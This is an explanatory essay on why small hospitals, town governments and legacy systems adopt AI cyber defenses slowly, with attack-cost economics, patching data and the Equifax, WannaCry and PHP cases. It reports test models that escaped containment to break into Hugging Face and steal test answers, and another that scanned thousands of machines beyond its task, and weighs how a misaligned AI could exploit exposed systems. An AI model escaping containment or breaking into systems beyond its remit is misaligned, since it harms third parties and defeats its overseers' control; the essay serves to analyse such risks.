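# Slow Adoption of AI Cyber Defenses in Hospitals, Local Governments and Legacy Systems

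## AI cyber defense, its slow adopters and the threat from misaligned AI

AI cyber defense is the use of artificial intelligence to protect computers by finding software flaws, writing fixes, listing an organization's machines and detecting intruders. The largest technology companies now do some of this routinely. Small hospitals, town governments and water utilities depend on software from such companies, often in old versions, and have far fewer people to maintain it.

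Microsoft is an example of the first group. On November 10, 2026, it released fixes for 1,093 flaws in Windows and its other products. According to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026), Microsoft was averaging around 100 a month a year earlier and credits AI for much of the increase. One of the tools behind this work, described in *Defense at AI speed* (Microsoft, 2026), runs more than 100 specialized AI agents over the company's code. Some agents look for suspicious passages, others debate whether an attacker could reach them, and a final stage tries to trigger the flaw to prove that it is real. In a test on a practice program with 21 planted flaws, the tool found all 21 and raised no false alarms.

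Now take a rural hospital. It may have one IT employee, who works part-time, as the Rural Health Information Hub puts it. Staff at a small hospital "probably do five different job roles in a given day", one interviewee told TechTarget, and some hospitals lean on the help desk to cover security. Microsoft knows this side too: Microsoft's *Rural Hospital Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) lists small budgets, aging systems and trouble recruiting specialists. Nobody at such a hospital is going to run 100 agents over anything. The practical question is whether that one employee installs the November fixes, and when. (Microsoft ships them in bundles, so this is nowhere near 1,093 separate jobs. But each bundle still has to go onto each machine, and it may break something there.)

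### The basic terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or equipment that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The November release included one in the email program Outlook. A specially made message file could cause Outlook to connect to an attacker-controlled computer without showing the usual warning, and the connection could give away information that lets the attacker pose as the user. *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) reports that a researcher found the vulnerability with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability to break in. In this case, it is the finished file plus a way to get a person to open it.

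Attackers already had an exploit for this flaw when Microsoft announced it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) therefore added it to the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog*, its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA gave federal agencies until the end of the month to deal with the flaw, a deadline that does not apply to county hospitals.

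A *patch* is a software change that removes a vulnerability. Microsoft released its patch for Outlook on November 10, but the patch protects a computer only once someone installs it. *Remediation time* is how long an organization takes to remove a known vulnerability from its machines. *Time-to-exploit* is the time from a patch's release to the first observed attack on the vulnerability, and it is negative when the attack comes first, as it did with Outlook.

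Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program and work back to the flaw. Only one of the flaws Microsoft patched in November was under attack on release day, but Dustin Childs of TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative, which tracks vulnerabilities, does not find that very reassuring. His explanation, quoted by Otto (2026) in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*, is that AI is better at working back from patches than at finding new flaws in software whose code is secret. If he is right, much of the danger now comes in the days and weeks after a release, for whoever installs the patch late.

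Some machines never get patched. A *legacy system* is hardware or software still in use after its maker has stopped supporting it, or built before current security practice. *Operational technology*, often called industrial control systems, means computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* mentions several reasons an available patch may not be installed: security staff have forgotten the machine, rules make medical devices hard to update, or testing each update before it goes live is a burden. An owner who cannot patch a machine can use a *compensating control*, a protection placed around the machine, such as cutting it off from the internet.

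A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The kind relevant here would also break into computers to pursue those goals. Companies sometimes use the word more loosely. When OpenAI reviewed what it called "misaligned model activity" in September 2026, the phrase covered undesired behavior in general. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that some of this activity consisted of agents reading public data on government sites.

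There is a real case of misalignment in the narrower sense. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing in a closed environment had found a way onto the open internet. The broadcaster DW reported that they then picked out Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a place that might help them with the test. They broke in to steal the answers. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, called it apparently the first known case of a misaligned AI escaping containment and attacking a third party on its own. The models were trying to get a test result, which is far from a plan to seize power, but nobody had asked them to break in.

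### The four jobs of AI defense

Finding flaws takes source code (the human-readable text of a program), substantial computing power, and people who can judge the results. Microsoft has all three for Windows, but it still has to assign each finding to someone, decide how serious it is, and set a release date for the fix. Google Cloud's *Vulnerability management with AI*, a guide for business customers, warns that deep scanning is too slow and expensive to apply to everything, and recommends that senior engineers check samples of what the AI reports. A small hospital writes little software and rarely has the code of what it buys, so this job falls to its suppliers. This mostly helps the hospital, because Microsoft only has to find a Windows flaw once for every Windows user to benefit. Joint efforts such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing also concentrate on widely shared software.

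AI tools that write fixes also start from source code. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Using advanced AI to fix critical software vulnerabilities*, introduced CodeMender, a Google agent that repairs code, partly because they expected people alone to struggle to keep up with the flaws AI was finding. CodeMender copies code into an isolated environment, changes the faulty part, tests the result and gives a developer the finished change to approve. Software suppliers do this work too, but customers have to install the new version. For that stage, Google Cloud advises testing automatically, trying each update on a few live machines first and keeping a quick way to undo it. A hospital laboratory that runs on a single server can't try an update on some of its machines before the rest.

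Listing an organization's machines takes no source code, but it does take access to every network the organization runs and someone who knows what each device is for and who is responsible for it. The inventory tools that Google Cloud describes are strongest on virtual machines, databases and code repositories. They are weaker on devices such as an infusion pump that one department bought in 2012 or a controller in a well house. According to the Center for AI Safety essay, even CISA has often had to use subpoenas to learn who owns a vulnerable infrastructure system, and owners fixed fewer than half of the problems it detected within the same year.

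Detecting intrusions requires sensors on the machines, a place to collect their records, and a person or program with authority to act on an alarm. This can work well. Hugging Face caught the intruding agent largely with its own AI-based defenses, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, but Hugging Face is an AI company. Google Cloud tells its customers that they must be able to act within minutes, and an employee who works 20 hours a week is on duty for only about 12 percent of the week. Joe Wivoda of the National Rural Health Resource Center, speaking to the Rural Health Information Hub, suggests that facilities without IT staff team up with others or contract the work out. A company that does such work for many organizations at once is called a *managed security provider*.

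So the two jobs where AI has made the most striking progress are done mainly by suppliers, while the hospital still has to install updates, know its own equipment and respond to alarms. AI can help with all three, but someone has to buy the tools, connect them and let them make changes to machines that patients depend on.

### The argument in four premises

The worry that slow adoption would help a misaligned AI depends on four claims:

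1. Small institutions and operators of old systems adopt defenses late.
2. AI defense protects only the places that adopt it.
3. Attackers' AI reaches those places sooner than the defenses do.
4. What stays exposed is useful enough to a misaligned AI to matter.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If only the first three were true, the result could be a lot of ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) with no particular benefit to a misaligned AI.

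"Late" in the first premise is a comparison, so the best evidence would be *adoption lag*, the time between a defense becoming available and a given share of organizations using it, measured separately for large and small organizations. Remediation times broken down by size would be nearly as good. Surveys are weaker evidence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), which calls slow adopters "trailing-edge organizations", cites a British government finding that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. But this figure counts policies, which people may not follow, and covers British businesses in general. If large companies turn out to be nearly as slow as small ones, the first premise needs rewriting. Still, the US government is acting as though small hospitals need outside help. *National cyber director rolls out latest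 pilot in South Carolina* (Starks, 2026) describes a six-month program, begun in October 2026, in which technology companies give rural hospitals free services and replace risky old devices. Officials have not said what happens after the program ends.

The Center for AI Safety essay almost states the second premise outright when it argues that better defensive techniques don't help defenders who fail to keep up. It also contains the best counterexample. Worms like Conficker, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine, are no longer common. One of the main reasons is that computer makers and internet providers began building in firewalls, which block unwanted connections, while the computers' owners mostly did nothing. Murphy and Stone accept that customers get some benefit from what the big companies spend on security, but think those customers run too much software of their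 own for that to be enough.

How far the premise holds therefore depends on which flaws attackers use. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti, whom Krebs quotes, says roughly four in ten of the flaws exploited in 2026 were in operating systems, browsers and similar products, where continuous patching works quickly. Another 44 percent were in tools for managing computers remotely and in "edge devices" (the equipment between a network and the internet), both of which need more looking after.

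For the third premise the obvious test is to set time-to-exploit against remediation time, for the same flaws and the same kind of organization. It matters just as much whether attackers bother. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, find growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in real attacks, which is a weaker claim than saying they reach small towns first. And most flaws seem to go unused. Of some 95,000 vulnerabilities cataloged in 2026 by early November, against only 217 additions to the KEV catalog, the ratio is about 440 to one. (It is a rough ratio, since CISA can add older flaws and misses attacks that nobody reports.)

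That ratio has two possible explanations. Most flaws may be too awkward to exploit or not worth the effort, in which case an unpatched hospital is safer than it looks and will probably stay so. Murphy and Stone favor the other explanation, that there have never been enough skilled attackers, so many easy targets were left alone. In their view, AI removes that shortage, so the past safety of these targets is a poor guide to the next few years. Data on how many flaws attackers exploit each year as AI gets cheaper should help show which explanation is right.

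Nearly all the data on these questions concern attacks by criminals and states. They are still informative about defenders, because a hospital has the same unpatched machines, staffing and budget whoever attacks it. The choice of target does depend on the attacker, since a ransomware gang wants money and fears arrest, while an AI system might not be influenced by either. The data therefore bear quite directly on the first two premises, partly on the third, and only a little on the fourth.

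The fourth premise needs different evidence, about what the exposed machines could supply (computing power, money, passwords, control of physical equipment) and what AI systems have gone after when they broke out of bounds. There are few cases, and they point in different directions. OpenAI's models chose Hugging Face for what it held. Virtualization Review's *Now Claude AI Goes Rogue* (2026) describes another 2026 incident, in which an Anthropic research model failed to reach the fictional target of a test, scanned roughly 9,000 others and got into one that had publicly exposed sensitive information. It later recognized that the machine had nothing to do with the test and stopped without being told to. Anthropic distinguishes this from a model deliberately developing its own objective, which seems fair. Even so, a system that will use any way in tends to end up in poorly secured machines,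 and in that respect the second incident looks more like the scenario the premise describes.

A machine that is easy to break into may still be of little use to a misaligned AI. An old pump controller cannot run a large AI model, though it might give the AI some control over a town's water. A clinic's office computers might serve as a hiding place, or as a route into a larger hospital whose network accepts connections from them. How much this access would help depends on what else the AI could reach, and someone who accepts the general argument that AIs could defeat humanity might still doubt that the attempt would involve a rural clinic.

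## Why small institutions spend little on security

Most small organizations have spent little on security without suffering much for it. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), run yearly by Britain's technology ministry, found that 43 percent of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. The median business among them put the cost of its most disruptive one at £0. Three-quarters put it at £200 or less, and only about one in twenty at £4,000 or more. Around half had faced only phishing (messages that try to trick staff into handing over passwords or money), so many of the reported attacks were presumably emails that someone deleted. A manager who sees these figures could reasonably decide to buy a van instead of a security system.

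### The bet on being left alone

Murphy and Stone think low spending was a defensible bet while skilled attackers were scarce. Breaking into an organization used to take a skilled person at nearly every step: choosing the target, preparing the exploit, getting from the first machine to the valuable ones. Well-paid software jobs drew some of these people away from crime, and the rest risked arrest, sometimes even when they lived abroad. Murphy and Stone call the resulting safety "security by obscurity". (In computing the phrase usually means hiding how a system works. Here it means being too dull to rob.)

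The paper's main text calls the bet broadly correct for the world of 2025, but a footnote says the assumptions behind it were probably wrong even then, because a single breach can devastate a company.

The attacker's side of the bet comes down to a simple condition. Someone who attacks for money goes ahead if

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of trying, including the risk of getting caught. Murphy and Stone put the same idea in words: nobody launches an attack when the next dollar spent on it brings back less than a dollar.

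In a hypothetical example, an attack on a clinic has a 2% chance of succeeding and brings in $5,000 if it does, so each attempt brings in $100 on average. If an attempt takes $2,000 of human labor, the attacker loses $1,900 on average and is better off leaving the clinic alone. If an AI does the work for $50, the attacker gains $50 on average, even though the clinic is no weaker or richer than before. Attacking 1,000 similar clinics would then cost $50,000 and bring in about $100,000 from about 20 successful attacks.

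The condition also gives the level of security that a clinic needs, since an attack pays only when p is greater than c/V. At $2,000 per attempt, that threshold is 0.4, so attacks would be unprofitable even if nearly two in five succeeded. At $50 the threshold is 0.01, and the clinic has to halve its risk, which might be manageable. At $5 it would have to cut its risk to a twentieth of the current level.

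For ransomware, the real sums are larger. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, puts the median ransom paid at $139,875, with 31 percent of victims paying. Keeping the invented 2 percent chance of success, that comes to roughly $870 per attempt, which is still less than $2,000 and far more than $50. (This is crude. A median isn't an average, and bigger victims probably pay more.)

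Murphy and Stone expect AI to lower c by doing attackers' routine work, letting people without much training attempt attacks, and removing clues that investigators rely on, such as reused tools and working hours. One of them used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model far weaker than those of late 2026, to exploit several serious vulnerabilities within hours, working from published descriptions and the software's change history. An older RAND study that they cite found that human researchers took about three weeks on average to turn a vulnerability into an exploit. The tasks aren't quite the same, because the published descriptions gave the AI a head start, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

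Another possible reason attackers left so many places alone is that they wanted to avoid doing so much damage that governments would have to come after them. In that case, cheaper attacks might not change much. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint gets harder to coordinate as more people join in, and that attackers are bad at predicting damage. The group accused of the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline, said afterward that it hadn't meant to cause widespread fuel shortages.

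The predicted surge had not shown up in Britain by the end of 2025. In DSIT's survey, which ran from August to December, the share of businesses noticing any breach or attack was the same as a year earlier, and the share reporting ransomware had fallen from 3 percent to 1 percent. This counts a little against Murphy and Stone, who wrote in August 2025 that they expected change in the near future. But AI models have improved a great deal since then, and the next survey will be a much better test.

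Extending the condition to a misaligned AI would require defining V as the machine's value for the AI's own goal and including in c the risk that someone notices and shuts the AI down, but nobody has measured either quantity.

### What happens when both sides spend more

If AI makes attackers more productive, it should do the same for defenders, and it isn't obvious who gains more. Murphy and Stone start from a result by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, who modeled the search for *zero-days*, meaning vulnerabilities that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system contains N vulnerabilities. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, in units such that one unit finds one vulnerability on average. The expected number of zero-days is then

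min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The attacker's expected number of zero-days is the number of vulnerabilities it finds multiplied by the fraction the defender has missed. If N = 10 and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days at one unit of effort each, 2.5 at five units, 0.9 at nine, and none at ten. More searching mostly helps the attacker at low effort, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but at high effort the defender has found nearly all of them and few are left to use.

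Murphy and Stone object that this good outcome requires the defender to keep up with the attacker. If the defender's effort (D) stays at one unit while the attacker's (A) rises from one to ten, the expected number of zero-days climbs from 0.9 to 9. For an organization that doesn't respond, more effort by attackers only makes things worse, and whether AI favors attack or defense in general hardly matters.

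The formula makes strong assumptions: the two sides find vulnerabilities independently, nobody adds new ones, and each unit of effort finds as many as the last until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same basic pattern in the variations they checked. They also noted that the defender benefits if automated tools tend to find the same flaws. That could matter a lot now that attackers and defenders can use similar AI models.

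This model does not fit a clinic very well. Garfinkel and Dafoe define "the defender" as everyone with an interest in fixing the software. For a clinic that runs Windows, D therefore includes all of Microsoft's searching, and it can rise enormously without the clinic spending anything. The model treats a vulnerability as gone once the defender finds it, but the clinic is protected only from flaws that have been removed from its own machines. Murphy and Stone therefore seem right about the clinic, but mainly because the formula leaves out the delay in installing patches.

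### Losses that fall on other people

Security is worth buying for a clinic if it reduces the clinic's own expected losses by more than it costs. But if thieves use a patient's stolen details to open credit accounts, much of the harm falls on the patient. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an *externality*. Murphy and Stone, citing Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), point out that companies are rarely liable for such costs and may rationally ignore them.

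These costs can far exceed the attacker's gain. WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread around the world in 2017, did more than $4 billion of damage and collected about $250,000 in ransom, according to Murphy and Stone. That is about $16,000 of damage for each dollar collected. So protecting a system may be worth a lot even when an attacker would gain little from it.

How much an institution gains from spending on security also depends on the security of the organizations connected to it. *Interdependent Security* (2003), by the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, gives the example of an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but also accepts bags transferred from other airlines. The more unscreened bags it accepts, the less protection its own spending on screening buys.

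A clinic may have less reason to pay for security when an organization it connects to is unprotected. In an invented example, a clinic has a 10 percent chance each year of a direct break-in that would cost it $100,000, and it can remove that risk for $8,500. Protection saves it $10,000 on average, so it should pay. But if the clinic is connected to an unprotected laboratory, an intruder has a 20 percent chance of reaching it through the laboratory, whatever the clinic does. One time in five, the clinic suffers the loss anyway, so the expected saving falls to $8,000, which is less than the protection costs. If the laboratory faces the same numbers, both stay unprotected, although each would have paid if the other had.

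Real organizations are connected enough for this to matter. A third party, such as a software or service supplier, played some part in 55 percent of the small-business breaches Verizon studied. Yet DSIT found that only 15 percent of British businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers.

Murphy and Stone would address the externality by letting people whose data leaks sue an organization that failed to follow reasonable practices, with a law setting the minimum for "reasonable". This would probably get the attention of a large company with lawyers, but Murphy and Stone doubt that it would move smaller organizations, which may not even know about the risk. A county hospital would also have to pay any damages out of the budget that was already too small. A ransomware attack that locks files without leaking them might not give anyone grounds to sue.

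### The security poverty line

Some organizations have little choice about their weak security. The security specialist Wendy Nather, who once ran IT security for the Texas Education Agency according to the security company Sophos, drew attention to them and coined the term *security poverty line* in 2011. *Buying down risk* (Herr, Morgus and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the line between organizations that can achieve mature security and those that can't, usually because they lack budget, expertise, capability or influence.

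Small institutions also often lack influence over their suppliers. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, describes influence in its account of a talk by Nather as the ability to get past whatever is blocking a fix. A large bank can tell a software supplier to repair a flaw or lose the contract, but a clinic that makes the same threat probably won't get the flaw fixed.

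Free tools may not help much, because a free intrusion detector still needs someone to answer its alarms at three in the morning. Among the smallest businesses DSIT surveyed, those with one to nine employees, only 3 percent of the people most responsible for security had a job specifically in IT. One proprietor had asked their grandchildren for advice but found that they "go too deep". According to Jisc, Nather complains that people design most security guidance and tools for organizations already above the security poverty line.

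Murphy and Stone suggest that governments fund or carry out security audits for organizations without their own experts. This would provide some expertise, at least during the audit, but not the staff to act on the findings. Even the credit bureau Equifax, which had far more staff than any clinic, ignored the main recommendations of an audit of its patching years before its 2017 breach.

### How much size matters

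The poverty line is a metaphor, and nobody has shown that there is a sharp line anywhere. DSIT's figures look more like a slope:

| Share of UK businesses, by number of employees | 1–9 | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave staff security training in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Have a formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Have a board member responsible for security | 29% | 37% | 52% | 68% |
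| Use an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |

DSIT's contractor questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses, mostly by telephone. Most of the answers describe what a business does, which makes them more useful than opinions, though nobody checked them. DSIT also asks for opinions, such as whether senior managers treat security as a high priority. Among large businesses, 100 percent said yes, which is a little hard to believe. The sample leaves out public bodies other than schools and colleges, so it includes no local governments or public hospitals. The survey would class a rural hospital with 300 employees as "large", even if only one of them worked in IT.

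In the last row of the table, large businesses report more attacks. This is probably because they are both more attractive targets and better at noticing attacks, but the survey can't separate the two effects.

The World Economic Forum (2026) uses the term "cyber inequity" for the gap between large and small organizations. It relies on an opinion survey of 804 business leaders in 92 countries (BusinessGhana, *Cyber Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats*, 2026). Small organizations, which the Forum defines by revenue, were twice as likely as large ones to call their resilience insufficient. About 46 percent of small organizations reported a lack of security skills, compared with 29 percent of large ones. But 316 of the respondents were chief information security officers. Organizations that employ one are unlikely to be among the poorest, so the survey probably leaves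 out the smallest organizations.

Opinions can also change much faster than defenses. Insurance Portal's *Balancing cybersecurity and competing business priorities* reports that in the previous year's edition, 35 percent of small organizations called their resilience inadequate, seven times the share in 2022. People probably became more worried or learned more about what they were missing, since it's hard to imagine that their security got seven times worse in three years.

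Verizon uses records of actual incidents supplied by almost a hundred organizations, including police forces, insurers and investigators. It counts a business as small if it has fewer than 1,000 employees. Such businesses made up about 96 percent of ransomware victims whose size was known. Verizon concludes that ransomware hits them disproportionately, but the 96 percent doesn't show this, because nearly all businesses are that small. To compare the risk to a typical small firm and a typical large one, Verizon would also need to know how many firms of each size were not victims.

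Verizon describes many of these attacks as opportunistic. The attackers searched widely and hit organizations whose stolen passwords were in circulation (38 percent) or that had unpatched equipment at the edge of their networks (29 percent). Obscurity had already stopped protecting institutions from this kind of attack. Automated scanning made the first step easy before AI did much of the work, so AI's main effect on c may be on the later steps, where someone has to find the valuable files and decide what to do with them.

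Sophos (2026), a ransomware survey by a company that sells protection against it, comes closest to comparing outcomes by size. Among organizations with 100 to 250 employees, 34 percent stopped an attack before the criminals encrypted files or made a demand, compared with 46 percent of those with 3,001 to 5,000 employees. That difference is much smaller than the differences in training and policies in DSIT's table, and more than half of the larger organizations also did not stop the attack that early. Small organizations clearly do less about security, but it is less clear how much worse they fare as a result.

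### Which defensive tasks AI makes cheaper

If AI can give an unskilled attacker an expert's abilities, it should be able to do the same for the clinic's IT employee. Murphy and Stone partly agree, depending on the task.

They expect AI to speed up the writing of patches, but don't think most systems are exposed because patches are written slowly. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that suppliers met its deadline for fixing 96.9 percent of the flaws it found. They also expect AI review to make new code safer. In 2025 they thought this would bring only a small advantage at first, because most of the code in use already existed and AI struggled to rework it. That judgment now seems wrong, at least for suppliers such as Microsoft, which has since used AI to find hundreds of flaws in old Windows code.

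They are more hopeful about detecting intruders, where they expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage eventually. An intruder has to act on the network to steal anything, and the owner can in theory watch all of it. With an up-to-date list of an organization's machines, AI could also work out which new vulnerabilities affect them. An employee with only 20 hours a week would then not have to spend time on a flaw in a feature that the clinic has switched off.

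AI defenses have to fit the particular network, and every organization has a different collection of machines, so each one has to pay for its own setup and upkeep. Code review tools are easier to reuse from one company to the next because programming languages are much the same everywhere. An attacker can also reuse a method, trying it on thousands of networks and accepting that it may fail on most of them.

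The clinic's saving depends on how much of the work requires expertise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the employee spends 10 hours a month working out which updates matter and 15 hours testing and installing them. If AI advice reduces the first task to almost no time, the total falls from 25 hours to about 15, a saving of about 40 percent. In the earlier example, the attacker's cost fell by 97.5 percent. If AI agents could also do the testing and installing, the clinic's percentage saving might come close to the attacker's, but the clinic would have to let software restart its machines without an employee's approval.

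A clinic might still wait to spend the money until attacks become common. Murphy and Stone think this would go badly because many others would be trying to hire the same few specialists at once, and modernizing old systems can take years even with enough people. Murphy and Stone recommend giving one senior person the authority to make security decisions, and measuring how long a critical patch takes to reach every affected machine. A part-time employee could start measuring this with a spreadsheet.

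## How a security fix reaches the last vulnerable machine

A clinic's spreadsheet would start on the day the clinic heard about a patch, but other people might have been working on the problem for months by then. A recent example is PHP, a programming language that runs some 70 percent of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released a patch for two vulnerabilities nicknamed PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, these let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in.

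### From discovery to public notice

Researchers found the underlying problem in 2024. Whittaker writes that it went unfixed because nobody could exploit it, and the PHP Foundation also blames awkward technical trade-offs and a shortage of specialists. In 2026 the security company Calif built working exploits with help from AI, which helped show that the problem was dangerous. According to EconoTimes' *Bitsight Finds China Patched Fewer PHP Hosts Than the U.S.* (2026), OpenAI says that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to identify one of the two vulnerabilities. Wiz, another company, found both independently. AI has probably sped up discovery more than any later step.

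Writing the patch took scarcer labor. The PHP project has only one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. AI can draft a repair quickly, but when millions of websites depend on the software, someone has to decide which of them the repair may break. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes Justin Cappos, a New York University professor who thinks AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. That is one expert's remark to a news agency, and tools like CodeMender may narrow the gap. Still, the October repair was incomplete, and PHP had to finish it in a November release, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Administrators who had installed the first update promptly then had to install another.

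Before announcing the flaws, the maintainers spent months getting the fix to the largest web hosting companies, a practice known as *coordinated disclosure*. Whittaker credits this with helping to avert a wave of mass break-ins, along with the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, so either the secret had leaked or someone else had found the flaws. AI probably can't shorten this step much, because companies have to prepare together and keep quiet until an agreed date. A town whose website was with one of the big hosts may have had the fix before its own staff knew there was a problem, while a town that ran its own server learned of the flaws only when they were announced to everyone, including attackers.

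Public notice of a vulnerability tends to come with a patch. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction v6*, an older study of vulnerabilities that attackers eventually used, found that the patch and the public listing coincided in more than 80 percent of cases. Only 16 percent of the vulnerabilities followed the most common sequence of stages, so PHP's route is one of many.

### From notice to a repaired machine

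After reading the notice, an administrator first has to find out where the organization runs PHP. CISA urged organizations to inventory their PHP installations and prioritize internet-facing systems. A complete inventory is hard to make because PHP also comes inside other products, such as a booking system or a staff portal that a contractor set up years ago. AI can quickly check a warning against the organization's list of machines, but if the portal isn't on the list, someone has to remember it or a scanner has to find it.

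The organization then tests whether its own programs still work with the new version. AI can write the tests and run them overnight if there is a spare copy of the system. Somebody still has to say which results are correct, and at a small hospital the only person who knows may be the laboratory manager.

Installing a patch often requires a restart, so the system's owner picks a *maintenance window*, a period when the system can be down. A web server may restart in seconds, but when a hospital restarts the server that holds patient records, nurses have to write on paper until it comes back, and the emergency department never closes. AI can suggest the quietest hour, but the server still has to restart, and someone at the hospital has to approve it.

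Installation is usually the quick part, and tools that update many machines at once are much older than today's AI. AI may be more useful when an installation fails, because it can read the error messages and help restore the old version.

The last step is to check that the vulnerability is gone, which is easy to skip when everything seems to be working. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) covers 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten common programs, using data from 8.4 million Windows computers (Schneier on Security, *Research on Patch Deployment*). One computer could hold several copies of the same flaw. Adobe Reader, for instance, contained code from Adobe's Flash Player, but the two programs got their updates separately. For 80 vulnerabilities in code that two programs shared, the patches came out a median of 11 days apart and at most 118. Dumitraș (2015), who worked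 on the study, adds that a patched computer can become vulnerable again if someone installs an old version or a new program that contains the old code. AI or an ordinary scanner can look for these leftovers if it has access to the whole machine.

A week after the PHP release, the security company Bitsight checked 9.47 million machines that it had earlier seen running vulnerable versions. It found the fix on 33.5 percent of them. The fix was on 68.6 percent of machines running versions that the PHP project still supported, but only 6.4 percent of those running older versions. These figures imply that about 56 percent of the machines were running unsupported versions. Some of those may have been safer than they looked, since other suppliers offer fixes for old versions. Updates also went faster where a hosting company managed PHP for its customers, so a small organization can get fixes quickly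 even if its own staff would be slow to install them.

### The system that Equifax missed

In 2017 thieves took personal data on about 148 million people from Equifax, even though a patch for the flaw they used had been available for two months. The flaw was in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications, and its maintainers published the patch on March 7. According to *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), a report by the US House Oversight Committee, the government warned Equifax the next day. On March 9, Equifax's security staff emailed more than 400 people and told them to patch any affected system within 48 hours.

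An old portal where consumers disputed errors in their credit files also ran Struts. According to a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, the mailing list was out of date, so the message did not reach the people who would have patched the portal. The security staff scanned for the flaw about a week after the warning and found nothing. A 2019 Senate report, *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity*, found that the scan had covered the portal's main folder but not the subfolder where Struts was.

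Outsiders had found the unpatched portal by March 10. The theft began in mid-May and lasted 76 days. The thieves used a file of unencrypted passwords to get into 48 other databases.

Equifax had no complete inventory of its systems, so nobody could check the replies and scan results against a list of systems that used Struts. An AI tool would very likely have detected Struts in the portal's code, but only if Equifax had run it on that code. Equifax's 48-hour rule would have looked excellent in a survey of security policies.

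### WannaCry in the British health service

On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. An exploit for the flaw, developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked onto the internet in April. On May 12, 59 days after the patch, the WannaCry worm used that exploit to reach the National Health Service (NHS).

NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, had sent hospitals in England critical alerts in March and April telling them to patch. But *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (National Audit Office, 2017) found that the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether hospitals had patched. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and some other services, and none had passed.

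The attack disrupted at least 80 trusts. The worm infected 34 of them and locked staff out of their devices. The other 46 were disrupted without being infected, many because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The NHS identified 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000. In five areas, patients had to travel farther for emergency care. The disruption might have been much worse, but that evening a security researcher registered a web address that the worm checked before doing its damage, and this stopped it from spreading.

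Most of the NHS machines that WannaCry infected ran an unpatched version of Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. People often associate the attack with Windows XP, which was obsolete by then. According to the National Audit Office, better management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected trusts even without the patch. AI that finds flaws or writes patches would have made little difference, because a patch already existed. Automated checks for unpatched machines might have helped, if someone had been responsible for acting on the results.

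### What Verizon measured

Recent data suggest that organizations still don't usually fix a vulnerability everywhere it appears. For its 2026 report, Verizon obtained records on more than 13,000 organizations from companies that scan their customers' networks. It counted only vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog, which organizations have the most reason to fix. A vulnerability counted as fully remediated if the organization had fixed every instance of it. The middle row below is 100 percent minus the other two rows.

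| KEV vulnerabilities found in each organization | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed on every affected machine | 38% | 26% |
| Fixed on some machines | 50% | 58% |
| Fixed on none | 12% | 16% |

Verizon also reports that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. It would be natural to read this as the time in which half of all KEV vulnerabilities get fixed, but that can't be right if only 26 percent were fully fixed. The 43 days describes completed fixes only. Verizon worked out a median for each company and then took the middle of roughly 10,600 such figures. A company that fixed three vulnerabilities within a week and ignored thirty others would look fast. (The number also changes as people repeat it: CIS's *Security Stagflation* calls it a mean.)

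The 26 percent figure may be a little too pessimistic, for a different reason. Verizon included vulnerabilities that were in the catalog by the end of 2025, and a company that first detected one in December had hardly any time to fix it. Verizon's data also predate the huge monthly releases of late 2026. The breach data run through October 2025, and the remediation data end about two months later.

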